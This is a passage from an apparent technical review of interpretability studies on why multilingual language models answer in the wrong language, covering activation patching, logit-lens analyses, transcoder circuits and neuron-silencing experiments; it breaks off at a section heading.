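By 2024, the better chat models had largely stopped answering in the wrong language when given a plain question in one of the benchmark's languages. Llama 3.1 70B, which replaced Llama 3, a model that often answered in the wrong language, had a monolingual LPR of 99.0, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 98.9. Prompts that asked for an answer in a different language remained harder. GPT-4o passed 92.4% of these cross-lingual prompts overall and 82.1% of the long, complex ones.

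None of the studies here tests the flagship models released in 2026. The closest models tested are OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. In *OLA*, they answered in English less than a quarter of the time when an English question contained Korean nouns, but when the prompt named a language, they almost always answered in that language.

The old difference between base and tuned models also still appears in the reasoning of small open models. Dobler and colleagues could train a model to reason in the prompt's language only if it already did so in at least 2.5% of its attempts, because a reward can reinforce only behavior that occurs. The Qwen3 base models, from 2025, all met this threshold. In most of the Qwen3 models that Alibaba had tuned further, Chinese was the only language other than English that did.

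## Does the model represent a concept apart from the language it will write it in?

The separate-control account assumes that a model has a concept representation shared across languages, but outputs alone cannot show whether it does. When OLMo 2 solved Chinese maths problems in English, it may have used one internal state for each concept, or separate Chinese and English states and a reliable way of converting one to the other. Most experiments that try to distinguish these possibilities use single words, so that each prompt has one meaning and one correct language.

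### Copying a state from one translation into another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues gave the 32-layer Llama 2 7B two prompts, one to translate the German "Buch" (book) into Italian and the other to translate the French "citron" (lemon) into Chinese. Each prompt starts with five finished translations between its two languages and ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer. As in the paper, BOOK and LEMON stand for the concepts, whatever word expresses them.

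The researchers copied the state at the final quotation mark of the BOOK prompt, after a given layer, into the same place in the LEMON prompt, then ran the remaining layers. They did this one layer at a time for 200 such pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer | Prompt that supplied the meaning | Prompt that supplied the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬, "lemon" in Chinese | LEMON | LEMON |
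| 12 to 16 | "limone", "lemon" in Italian | LEMON | BOOK |
| 17 to 31 | "libro", "book" in Italian | BOOK | BOOK |

The answer "limone" shows that the output language reaches the final position before the concept does. A copy at layer 14 replaces everything that the LEMON prompt had built up at the final quotation mark, but the word "citron" remains at its earlier position, where later layers can still read it. Since the model wrote "limone", the copied state must already have specified Italian but cannot yet have contained BOOK, and the later layers took the word to translate from the LEMON prompt. From about layer 16, the copied state also contains BOOK.

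So the model sets the output language a few layers before the concept arrives, and it seems to set it only once. When the model wrote "limone", the LEMON prompt still contained five examples with Chinese answers, but the layers after the copy did not use them to correct the language.

Copies at layers 0 to 11 changed nothing. Dumas and colleagues checked why by copying from a prompt with the same layout but random words in random languages, which leaves the model no task to infer. Accuracy still did not fall in those layers, so the final position apparently holds only a marker for where the answer goes until about layer 11.

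The order is less clear in other models. The stage with the right meaning but the wrong language was smaller in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that these models compute the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

### One state per concept, or one per concept and language

Two different arrangements could produce these results. On the additive hypothesis, the state for a concept $C$ in a language $\ell$ is a sum,

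$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell,$$

where $z_C$ depends only on the concept, $z_\ell$ depends only on the language, and the two lie in subspaces at right angles to each other. This is the decomposition that holds roughly for the reading half of the translation model NLLB-200, minus its average and error terms.

On the entangled hypothesis, the model does not represent a concept apart from its language. BOOK in German and BOOK in Dutch are two different states, and no part of either can be changed to switch the language without also changing the concept. The model would still set the output language first, but it would then need a procedure specific to translating from German into Italian. With 15 languages, an entangled model would need 210 such procedures, one for each ordered pair, while an additive model would need only 15 routes from concepts to words, one for each output language.

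Averaging can separate the two. Suppose researchers take the states for BOOK in $k$ languages and average them. On the additive hypothesis the result is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C^{\ell_i}} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}.$$

If a model represents a concept separately from its language, averaging the concept's states across languages preserves the concept part and blends only the language part. In a toy example where the first coordinate carries the concept and the second the language, BOOK might lie at (3, 1) in German, (3, 2) in Dutch and (3, −3) in Russian. The average is (3, 0), which still represents BOOK. If concept and language are entangled, the states might instead lie at (3, 1), (−2, 4) and (−1, −5). Their average, (0, 0), is far from all three, so there is no reason to expect the model to treat it as BOOK.

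### What averaging did

For this test, Dumas and colleagues copied the state at the last token of the word to be translated, not at the final quotation mark. They replaced it at a chosen layer and every later one, because information from the word reaches the final position over several layers.

With a state from a single BOOK prompt, the model wrote BOOK in Chinese with very high probability as long as the replacement began by layer 15, even though every example in the BOOK prompt had an Italian answer. The state at the word therefore supplied the concept, and the output language came from elsewhere in the LEMON prompt. This result is consistent with both hypotheses.

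Then they averaged states from several prompts, in which the word for BOOK was in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and the examples asked for translations into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian or Korean. The probability of the Chinese word rose above its level with the single-language state, whereas the entangled hypothesis predicts a drop. The same increase appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

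The researchers compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, in which the other languages correct the model when it slightly misreads a word in one language. As a control, they averaged over five prompts with different examples but the same two languages. This did not help, so the gain comes from mixing languages, not from averaging in general.

The gain from averaging also suggests that the additive formula is only approximate. If every state were exactly a concept part plus a language part, the concept part of a single state would already be perfect, and averaging could help only by diluting the language part. More likely, each state also includes an error specific to its combination of concept and language, as in NLLB-200. If the errors in five languages are independent and about equally large, averaging leaves about 45% of a typical error ($1/\sqrt{5}$). Concept and language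 would then be somewhat entangled in each single-language state, but not enough to stop the model from using it.

Another experiment had the model write definitions rather than single words. The prompt showed a few words with their definitions, and the researchers replaced the state at the last word with an average state for another concept. The model then defined that other concept. In semantic similarity, these definitions were as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when asked directly, or slightly closer. The similarity measure comes from a multilingual model built to place translations near each other, so it tests the content of the definitions but is a poor test of their language.

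One weakness of the averaging test is that Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the average contained some of the model's state for the Chinese word itself.

### A larger test, repeated throughout training

*When Meanings Meet* removes that weakness by excluding English and both languages of the test prompt from the average. For a prompt from French to English, it averages over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. It uses 256 pairs of nouns, many of them abstract, and counts an answer as right only if the whole word matches, whereas Dumas and colleagues measured the probability of the word's first token. For most language pairs, the model produced the transplanted concept at least about as accurately as it translated the same word normally.

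The study followed EuroLLM 1.7B through 26 checkpoints saved during pretraining, the first after about 48 billion of 4 trillion tokens. Translation from transplanted concepts worked about as well as ordinary translation from early on, although this means little at the first two checkpoints, where much of the output was gibberish. The results don't fit the idea that the model first learns separate states for each language and merges them later.

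The shared states weren't simply English ones either. As a control, the researchers took states from prompts that only asked the model to copy an English word. When the output language was Chinese or Russian, these states did no better than states averaged over other languages, and sometimes did worse. But in OLMo 2 7B, trained on English data with only stray text in other languages, the English states generally did better than the average. How much the shared space centres on English therefore seems to depend on the training data.

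Native speakers also labelled the outputs by hand, which changes how to interpret the gain from averaging. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". In normal translation the model sometimes chose "avocado", but with the averaged state it wrote "attorney", which the test expected. It copied the French "tour" unchanged into English, but wrote "tower" with the averaged state. In such cases averaging removed an ambiguity of one language or stopped the model from copying, without making it better at translating. The state for a word in one language is therefore not purely a concept, since it carries that word's ambiguities.

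The output language mattered more than the input language. The averaged states helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese, and least when it was Russian. Wrong answers were usually partly right, such as "dress" for "skirt", and in Russian they were more often the right word in the wrong grammatical form. These are wording errors that a better choice of output language would not fix, because the prompt had already set the right language and the model had largely captured the concept.

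Translation improved in the last tenth of EuroLLM's pretraining, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. At that point the developers switched from parallel text that mostly paired other languages with English to text that paired many languages directly with each other. They also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4%, so the change in parallel text may not explain all of the improvement.

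### Why English words appear in the middle layers

An earlier finding seems to contradict the idea of a language-neutral state. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) applied the logit lens to three sizes of Llama 2. When a prompt asked for the Chinese word for the French "fleur", the middle layers decoded to the English "flower", and only the last layers decoded to the Chinese word. The same thing happened when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. English makes up 89.7% of Llama 2's training data, and a natural reading is that the model translates its input into English, works in English, and then translates the result into the output language.

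Wendler and colleagues describe three phases in the 80-layer 70B model. Up to layer 40, the logit lens gives a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary. It gives the English word from layer 41 to 70 and the Chinese word from layer 71 on. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output from every layer, which would have hidden the English phase.

To test whether the middle layers contain English, the researchers measured how strongly the model's states point towards the vectors of the output vocabulary overall. Up to layer 70, the value was about 20% of a typical token vector's, and then it rose to about 30%. Most of the state in the middle layers therefore lies in directions that the logit lens can't read. The researchers conclude that these layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model learned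 mostly from English. On this view, the lens shows "flower" because it is the nearest word to the concept.

The patching results support this reading. In Llama 2 7B, the state at the final position determines the output language from about layer 12, long before the lens shows words in that language. The lens favours English words until roughly the last five layers. An English word in a middle layer is therefore normal even when the answer comes out in Chinese, and doesn't by itself indicate that a response is about to go wrong.

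Wendler and colleagues found a smaller English phase when the model only had to repeat a word. In Chinese, where every test word was a single token, the probability of the correct word rose together with that of the English one. They suggest that the English phase shrinks when the vocabulary has single tokens for a language's words. If so, part of what looks like English-centred thinking comes from how the tokenizer splits words.

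### Factual recall and the opposite order

A translation prompt contains the concept the model has to express, but to complete "The capital of France is", the model has to find the concept itself. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues studied this in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), using two decoder-only models, XGLM 7.5B and EuroLLM 9B, and mT5, which has a separate encoder. They copied the state at the last token of an English prompt into a second prompt, again layer by layer.

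| State copied from | State copied into | Answer after copying at some layers | What the state contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | Berlin | The relation "capital of", but no answer yet |
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | París | The relation, but not yet English |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | Berlin, in its English spelling | English, but not yet the answer |

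XGLM and EuroLLM represent the relation first, then the output language, then the answer. Copying the hidden state from the middle layers of an English prompt into a Spanish prompt can transfer the relation "capital of" without making the answer English. Copying from later layers also makes the answer English, but the model still takes the country from the Spanish prompt. In still later layers, the state contains the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language appear at about the same layers, and the study could not determine whether they are separate there.

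Both papers describe this as the opposite of the order in translation, where the output language comes first. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the task in a translation prompt is more or less the output language itself, and nothing corresponds to "capital of". In both experiments, the language is in place before the word that answers the question. Fierro and colleagues add that the question can be in place before the language, and that its representation works across languages. For some languages, the relation taken from an English prompt raised the probability of the correct answer above its normal level.

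The results leave open what form the answer takes when the model retrieves it. In the three-stage picture, the model would first retrieve a language-neutral concept and later put it into Spanish. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) starts from a similar hypothesis, in which recall is English-centred and the late layers convert the answer into the output language. Fierro and colleagues call the retrieval step language-specific, because the language is already present when it begins. Their patches can't settle the matter, since copying a state that contains both the language and the answer moves both. The separate-control account depends little on which version is right, because under either one the model can combine the same relation with different output languages.

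The whole experiment uses only facts that the model gets right. For XGLM, this left 1,812 facts in English and 6 in Japanese, so the researchers had to drop Japanese and several other languages. The pattern therefore describes only successful multilingual recall.

### What circuit tracing adds

Patching moves a whole state at once, so it can't show what each part of the state does. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for those parts. Its main tool is the cross-layer transcoder, a helper network trained to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward neurons from a small number of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. Researchers then compute an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next token. To test the graph, they turn a group of features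 up or down and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a summary by the software developer Willison (2025), the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. In a different part of the study, on how the model declines questions about unknown people, the researchers had to change features by amounts that were quite large compared with their normal activity. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Multilingual circuits found with the same method may also be incomplete.

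Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the training data. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one model on the other four languages without any English. For each feature they counted how often it was active in each language. If $p_l$ is the share of its activity in language $l$, the multilingual score is

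$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l.$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern, and so did the model that had never seen English, whose score peaked in layers 5 and 6. Shared middle layers therefore don't depend on English, which supports the interpretation that "flower" reflects a bias in a shared space. The 4-layer models didn't show the pattern, so depth seems to matter, although the researchers call the pattern a property of the architecture.

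The score is limited as evidence about meaning because it rises with how evenly a feature is active across languages, so a feature for digits or full stops could score near 1 without representing any concept. The attribution graphs are more informative. For prompts about seasons or opposites, they contained clusters of multilingual features in the middle layers and mostly language-specific features in the early and late layers.

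How separable language features are from meaning depends on the layer. Near the output, Harrasse and colleagues find a small set of frequently active features that encode language identity. They could change the output language by suppressing one language's features and substituting another's. This is close to what the separate-control account predicts, and steering experiments test it more directly. In the early layers, features that looked language-specific often represented a single token. Some did signal the output language, as Anthropic's researchers had also found, but only in certain contexts, such as after a quotation mark.

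Function words are a harder case, because the circuits for determiners, such as "the" and "a", stayed largely language-specific. This is unsurprising, since languages differ in whether they have articles and in what an article has to agree with, and there may be no shared concept behind them. If a language control acted only on the last step from concept to word, other mechanisms would have to handle such words.

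The same study found three causes for its models' worse performance outside English. The late language features were weaker, as expected under the separate-control account, but so were the shared clusters in the middle layers. The third cause was the tokenizer, which split Arabic words into small fragments even with a balanced vocabulary, so the first layers, up to layer 3, were used to put the words back together. Failures in a weaker language can therefore begin well before the model selects its output language.

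### From single words to ordinary answers

For common nouns and simple facts, a language model probably has a state for the concept that works across languages and that it can combine with different output languages. These experiments support this across several model families and methods, and the strongest evidence is causal. The additive formula is a good approximation for these words, though concept and language remain somewhat entangled.

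An ordinary answer also contains articles, verb endings and word order, which are specific to each language, and it may contain concepts that have no counterpart in other languages. Dumas and colleagues give the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of the kind of word they did not test. It is quite possible that a sentence of chat is partly entangled with its language even if none of its nouns are.

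The prompts also leave little doubt about the output language, because they either contain language labels and five examples or are sentences that need only one more word. A chat model usually has to infer the language, and Command R got this wrong after one earlier turn in another language. A model could choose the language well or badly even if its states for concepts and languages were completely separate. The patching results therefore support the account's claim that languages share concepts, but they don't show whether training leaves control over output language weak.

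They also don't cover the effect of tuning. Fierro and colleagues left out instruction tuning, *When Meanings Meet* deliberately used checkpoints from pretraining, and none of the patching studies compares a base model with a chat model made from it. Li and Murray explain wrong-language output by proposing that fine-tuning makes the states for different languages more alike. In the additive formula, this would mean that $z_\ell$ shrinks while $z_C$ stays the same. Repeating the BOOK and LEMON experiment on a base model and its English-tuned version would show whether this happens.

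The researchers deliberately caused a selection error by replacing a single state in the middle of the network. The model then wrote "limone", which had the right meaning but was in a language nobody had asked for. This shows that an error in the language signal alone is enough to produce a correct answer in the wrong language, but the wrong-language answers that users see may still have a different cause.

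## Where inside the network does a switch to the wrong language arise?

In the patching experiments, researchers made a model write in the wrong language. Nie and colleagues instead studied wrong-language answers that Llama 3 8B gives without any intervention, and they place the fault in the last few layers of the network. They used the monolingual prompts of the Language Confusion Benchmark, about 100 per language from each of its prompt collections. All the models they studied were instruction-tuned, and the main comparison is between Llama 3 8B and a version of it with multilingual instruction tuning.

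Llama 3 8B had an average LPR of 36.5, compared with 96.8 for the sibling. The share of Llama 3 8B's lines in the right language was 39.9%. The passing responses account for 36.5 points of that share, so the failing 63.5% of responses add only about 3.5 points, and roughly one line in twenty of a failing response was in the right language. Most failures were therefore like the English article on rowing, with the whole answer in the wrong language.

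### Changing one token

Nie and colleagues first tested how much depends on the confusion point, the first token in an unintended language. In each confused response, they replaced that token with the one the sibling produced at the same position and scored the result again. The average LPR rose from 36.5 to 68.9, so replacing one token repaired about half of the failures.

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so once an answer contains a Russian word, more Russian becomes more likely. The LPR rose from 28.0 to 78.6 in Russian and from 34.0 to 86.0 in Italian. These results show that the first wrong token has a large effect on what follows, but they don't show which part of the network produced that token.

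The repair also often failed to last. Hindi reached only 37.0 and Korean 45.0, and in the responses that still failed, only about one line in seven was in the right language. Llama evidently went back to the wrong language soon after the corrected token. Some of the new tokens may have been digits, names or punctuation marks, which do little to keep the output in Korean. A useful control would be to insert the Korean token that Llama itself rates most likely, since the sibling's token may also carry over some of the sibling's better ability to begin the answer.

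### Where the layers diverge

To see how a wrong token arises, Nie and colleagues applied the tuned lens at the position just before the confusion point. At every layer, they used fastText to sort the ten most likely tokens by language, then counted the tokens in each language and summed their probabilities. They did the same for responses that stayed in the right language and compared the two groups in several languages, including Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese.

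English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both correct and confused responses, as they do in Llama 2 when it answers correctly. In the correct responses, target-language tokens sharply overtook the English ones in the last few layers, but in the confused responses English stayed dominant or even gained. Nie and colleagues conclude that confusion occurs when the last layers fail to move from a mostly English-like space of concepts to the words of the target language, rather than through a gradual drift.

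The two groups had to differ at the last layer because the researchers sorted the responses by output language. But they looked alike until a few layers earlier, which rules out a slow build-up of English detectable with the lens.

However, the lens could have missed an earlier cause. Patching in Llama 2 7B revealed a signal for the output language many layers before the lens showed words in that language. If Llama 3 8B had already set that signal to English by layer 15, late layers that worked correctly would still produce English, and the lens results would look the same as if those layers were at fault.

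Patching could separate these two possibilities. Researchers would copy a middle-layer state from a run in which the model is about to answer in Arabic into a run in which it is about to answer in English by mistake. If the answer came out in Arabic, the late layers were working and the error arose earlier. If it still came out in English, the error more likely arose in the late layers. Nie and colleagues report no such test, so their trace shows where the error becomes visible, which may be well after it began.

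### Scoring the neurons

The researchers next looked for the feed-forward neurons responsible. They scored each neuron by how much it raises the probability of the wrong token. Take a neuron in layer $l$ that adds the vector $v^l$, and let $w$ be the token at the confusion point. The neuron's importance is

$$\text{Imp}(v^l) = \log p(w \mid h^{l-1} + A^l + v^l) - \log p(w \mid h^{l-1} + A^l),$$

where $h^{l-1}$ is the incoming residual stream, $A^l$ is the attention heads' contribution, and $p$ is the probability that the output vocabulary layer would give to $w$ from that state. In words, it is the log-probability of the wrong token with the neuron's contribution minus the log-probability without it. If an English word has a probability of 0.20 without the neuron and 0.30 with it, the score is log 0.30 − log 0.20, or about 0.41. A neuron that lowers the probability gets a negative score.

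The neurons with the highest scores were concentrated in the final layers. This is probably due in part to the score, which counts only a neuron's direct effect on the prediction. An early neuron that sets the language for later layers could score close to zero. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) provides better support for this concentration. It instead selected neurons by how unevenly they are active across 21 languages. In versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse, these neurons also clustered in the deeper layers, and the output language emerged mainly at the end of the network. The late layers clearly contain much of the machinery for specific languages, but these findings don't show whether a wrong choice of language starts there.

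Nie and colleagues then scored the same neurons in the sibling model. Most of those that mattered at confusion points were much less important after the multilingual tuning. A few stayed important, and the researchers think these carry general meaning.

### Silencing 100 neurons

The last step tested the neurons causally. For each language the researchers chose 100 neurons and set their activity to zero while the model generated its answers. They compared three ways of choosing:

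- by frequency, taking the neurons that most often ranked as important across the confused responses;
- by summed importance, taking the neurons with the highest total score;
- by comparison, taking the neurons whose importance fell most between Llama 3 8B and the sibling.

The table gives the percentage of lines in the right language, and its averages exclude English. Choosing by frequency barely changed the average (35.7 before, 35.8 after), so the table omits it.

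| Language | Llama 3 8B | One token replaced | Neurons silenced, summed importance | Neurons silenced, comparison | Sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74.3 | 95.4 | 93.4 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Italian | 39.8 | 87.5 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Spanish | 77.2 | 95.3 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 99.3 |
| Russian | 28.2 | 83.1 | 50.3 | 89.4 | 100.0 |
| Chinese | 24.0 | 64.1 | 80.6 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Arabic | 33.4 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 85.5 | 98.7 |
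| French | 63.2 | 86.5 | 74.8 | 83.2 | 96.9 |
| Hindi | 16.5 | 47.6 | 60.0 | 82.7 | 97.5 |
| German | 23.0 | 62.3 | 40.3 | 80.8 | 100.0 |
| Indonesian | 27.3 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 78.9 | 94.2 |
| Vietnamese | 14.8 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 97.9 |
| Turkish | 37.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| Japanese | 17.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 95.8 |
| Korean | 23.5 | 48.6 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 100.0 |
| Average | 35.7 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 77.8 | 97.9 |

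Silencing only 100 neurons more than doubled the share of lines in the right language. The frequency method serves as a rough control. The neurons it selected were also important at confusion points, but silencing them didn't change the output language, so the improvement doesn't come from disturbing just any 100 important neurons.

The researchers also chose neurons using one set of prompts and tested the edited model on another. Line accuracy still rose from 39.9% to about 74%, so the edit's benefit was not limited to the prompts used to find the neurons.

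Nie and colleagues describe the edit as on par with multilingual tuning for most languages, though their abstract says "for many languages". Even "many" is generous. The edited model came within five points of the multilingually tuned sibling in Portuguese, Chinese and Italian, and within ten in Spanish. In the other ten languages, the gap ranged from about 11 points in Russian to 60 in Korean. In Turkish, choosing neurons by summed importance worked ten points better than choosing them by comparison, which suggests that no single method finds the right neurons for every language.

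The best method needs the multilingually tuned sibling, because the researchers find the neurons by seeing which ones multilingual tuning weakened. A developer who has the sibling could use it instead of editing the original model. The edit does have one advantage, since the edited model's examples were clean, while the sibling sometimes put HTML tags and odd formatting into its answers, probably because of noisy tuning data. But the edit is more useful as evidence about what multilingual tuning changes.

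### What the edit cost

The measured losses on other tasks were small. On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the average over nine languages fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. Accuracy at sorting product reviews into positive and negative fell from 98.4% to 98.2%.

Accuracy in some languages changed more than the XNLI average, in both directions. Vietnamese fell from 46% to 37%, Russian from 37% to 30% and Arabic from 42% to 37%, while Turkish rose from 46% to 52%. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%, so the original model was already poor at this task and its accuracy had little room to fall. Both tasks also need only a label, so they can't show whether a long Arabic answer from the edited model contains the same facts as the English answer it replaced. Testing the separate-control account requires that comparison.

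Fluency seemed to improve. The researchers measured the perplexity of the answers with XGLM, a small multilingual model with 564 million parameters, and the average fell from 25.8 to 21.8. But many of the original answers to Arabic or German prompts were in English, and the edited ones were mostly in Arabic or German, so the two numbers partly compare different languages. The measurements also leave out Indonesian and three of the four languages in which the edit worked worst (Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese).

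### Removing a push or repairing a choice

The edit shows that certain late neurons help cause confusion in Llama 3 8B, but not that they choose the output language. The importance score picks out neurons that raise the probability of the wrong token, which for this model is usually English, so silencing them may only make English less likely.

Suppose the English token has a score of 12 in the output vocabulary layer, the Arabic token has 11, and no other token matters. English then has a probability of 73%. If the late neurons contributed 2 points to the English score, silencing them lowers it to 10, and Arabic now has a probability of 73%. The right language becomes more likely only because the English score fell. The Arabic score stayed the same, and nothing in the network had to detect that the user wrote in Arabic.

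Nie and colleagues added up the probability of target-language tokens among the ten most likely tokens, before and after the edit. It rose from 8.6% to 37.3% in Chinese and from 8.4% to 39.3% in Italian. In Hindi it rose only from 12.0% to 13.7%, although the share of Hindi lines went from 16.5% to 82.7%. In Turkish it fell from 29.5% to 23.5%, while the share of Turkish lines rose by about 20 points. The edit evidently did little to make Hindi and Turkish words more likely, so the gain in those languages may have come mostly from weaker English. These numbers are rough because fastText is unreliable on single tokens.

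Two further tests would help show whether the edit only removes a push towards English. The first is to give the edited model English prompts, which the existing results don't include. A push towards English is useful when the user writes in English, so if the edit only removes that push, English answers should get worse, perhaps by drifting into other languages. The second is to edit the neurons chosen for Arabic and test the model in Hindi or German. If one set works for all of them, the neurons probably promote English in general. If each set works only for its own language, the mechanism must depend on the target language, which would be closer to a real choice between languages.

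If a mechanism selects the output language, disabling it should make the model worse at answering in the user's language. Researchers look for this decline when they ablate other language components. When Nie and colleagues silenced a set of neurons, Llama instead got better at answering in the user's language, so whatever makes it answer in Arabic must lie outside that set.

The separate-control account therefore remains plausible. A weak signal for the user's language could be present all along but be outweighed by a stronger push towards English. Multilingual tuning could then work by reducing the push, strengthening the signal, or both. Nie and colleagues' comparison shows that it reduces the push. They did not compare Llama 3 8B with its own base model, so we can't tell from their results whether the push came from instruction tuning or pretraining.

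### The translation barrier

A failure in the late layers could also be a problem with vocabulary. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a model first solves a task in a way that depends little on the target language, then translates the result into that language in its last layers. On this view, many poor outputs come from the second step, as when the model has found the concept "cat" but can't produce the Marathi word for it.

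The test used single words, where "solving the task" just means understanding the word. The 400 English words were split equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and their translations and synonyms in 36 languages came from Google Translate. Two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, translated each word from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into every target language. The instruction was always in English and named both languages.

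The researchers read the output of the last ten layers with the logit lens. They counted a middle layer as correct if it gave the right meaning in any language except the source language, and the final layer as correct only if it gave an accepted word in the target language. For a word $x$, let $s(x)$ be 1 if at least one middle layer was correct and 0 otherwise, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the final layer was correct and 0 otherwise. The translation loss is

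$$TL(x) = s(x) - f(x),$$

which is 1 when a middle layer had the right meaning and the final word was still wrong. Adding this up over all words and dividing by the number of final failures gives the proportion of failures that the translation step accounts for. Suppose that a model gets 35 of 100 words right, and that in 39 of the other 65 cases some middle layer had the right meaning. The proportion is 39/65, or 60%.

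Llama's average results were close to those in this example, with a final accuracy of 35.0% and a translation share of 59.4%. Translation accounted for more than half of the failures in 78% of Llama's language pairs and 65% of Aya's. For Spanish to Marathi in Llama, it accounted for 91.1%. Aya's translations from Telugu, which it doesn't officially support, were among the exceptions. For these, a middle layer had the right meaning for only about a quarter of the words, so most failures arose before the translation stage.

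The middle layers did not always produce English words. English accounted for 48.5% of the correct middle-layer words in Llama and 30.7% in Aya. When a Hindi word meaning "animal" should have been translated into Turkish, one middle layer gave the Korean word with the Turkish plural ending "lar", so the output at that layer was already partly in the target language.

The measured share is probably too high. The middle layers count as correct if any of several layers gives a right answer in any of some 35 languages, while the final layer has only one chance. The lists of accepted words are also shorter for languages with less text online, averaging 9.5 words per concept in Spanish but 2.3 in Marathi, 1.3 in Cebuano and 1 in Amharic. A correct Cebuano synonym missing from the list counts as a translation failure, and this happens most in the languages for which Bafna and colleagues report the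 highest shares.

Their results also give some evidence against a clean division into two steps. In Aya, the share of words whose meaning some middle layer represented correctly was 32.9 points higher when translating the same Spanish words into English than into Amharic. The target language therefore affects how well the model solves the task.

### Selection errors or wording errors?

The two papers place failures in the same few layers but describe different faults. A push towards English would cause selection errors, while the translation barrier would cause wording errors. Bafna and colleagues' translation share doesn't distinguish the two, because it counts both the English word "cat" in place of a Marathi one and a misspelt Marathi word as failed translations. When the target is Marathi, their layer-by-layer plots show the models moving away from correct words in other languages without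 reaching correct Marathi ones. Such failures make an answer worse but don't necessarily put it in the wrong language.

For Llama 3 8B, three comparisons favour selection errors. In one, the model had an LPR of 63 in Spanish and 19 in German on the same collection of machine-translated prompts. If missing vocabulary caused the confusion, it should depend on how well the model knows each language, but German has plenty of text online.

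The LPR also varied within a single language. In Arabic, it was 53 on human-written prompts, 30 on human-corrected translations and 16 on the machine-translated collection, although Llama's Arabic vocabulary was the same each time. The prompts differ in topic, and some may need rarer words, but the threefold difference more likely reflects how strongly the prompts pushed the model towards one language or another.

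In a third comparison, of model sizes, Bafna and colleagues repeated part of their test on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which understood about as many words as the 8-billion version but produced more of them correctly in the target language. If whole-response confusion came from the translation step, larger models should show much less of it. Yet the tuned Llama 3 70B had an LPR of 46.0 on the benchmark's monolingual prompts, not far above the 36.5 of the 8-billion version.

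Stray words are more likely to be wording errors. In one example, Bafna and colleagues applied the logit lens to a sentence that a model was translating from French into German. Three layers before the end, the output read "But zuerst müssen ihr müssen zwei2 things über mich weter", and the last layer turned it into nearly correct German. The text that the lens reads from late layers evidently normally contains some English words. If the last layers failed to convert one of them, the user would see an English "things" in a German sentence, much like the "would" in Command R's Korean answer.

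Researchers could test each confusion point directly by giving the same model the sentence up to the wrong word and explicitly asking it to translate that word into the intended language in that context. If the model can't, the original mistake was probably a wording error. If it can, the word was available, and the model either selected the wrong language or happened to sample an unlikely word. The text after the confusion point is also evidence, since a model that lacked only one word should return to Korean after it, whereas a model that selected English should continue in English. Wording errors should also be more common with rare words, while selection errors should depend mainly on the prompt.

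Nie and colleagues report only line-level scores, which mostly miss single words in the wrong language, and Bafna and colleagues tested only prompts that name the target language. Their results therefore cover different kinds of failure, and the translation barrier could explain single wrong-language words well even if it explains almost none of Llama's English answers to Korean questions.

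## Could sampling and the output vocabulary explain the switches instead?

Sampling alone may cause a language switch, even if the model's control over output language isn't faulty. A model draws each token at random from its likely candidates, and occasionally a candidate is in the wrong language. If the chance of drawing such a token is one in a thousand at each step, about 10% of 100-token answers will contain at least one. The answer may then continue in the wrong language, as the one-token repairs of Llama 3 8B's answers suggested.

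On this view, the error arises only after the model has computed its final internal state, either in the scores from the output vocabulary layer or in the random draw. Researchers can test both possibilities by changing the scores or the sampling while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

### Uncertainty at the confusion point

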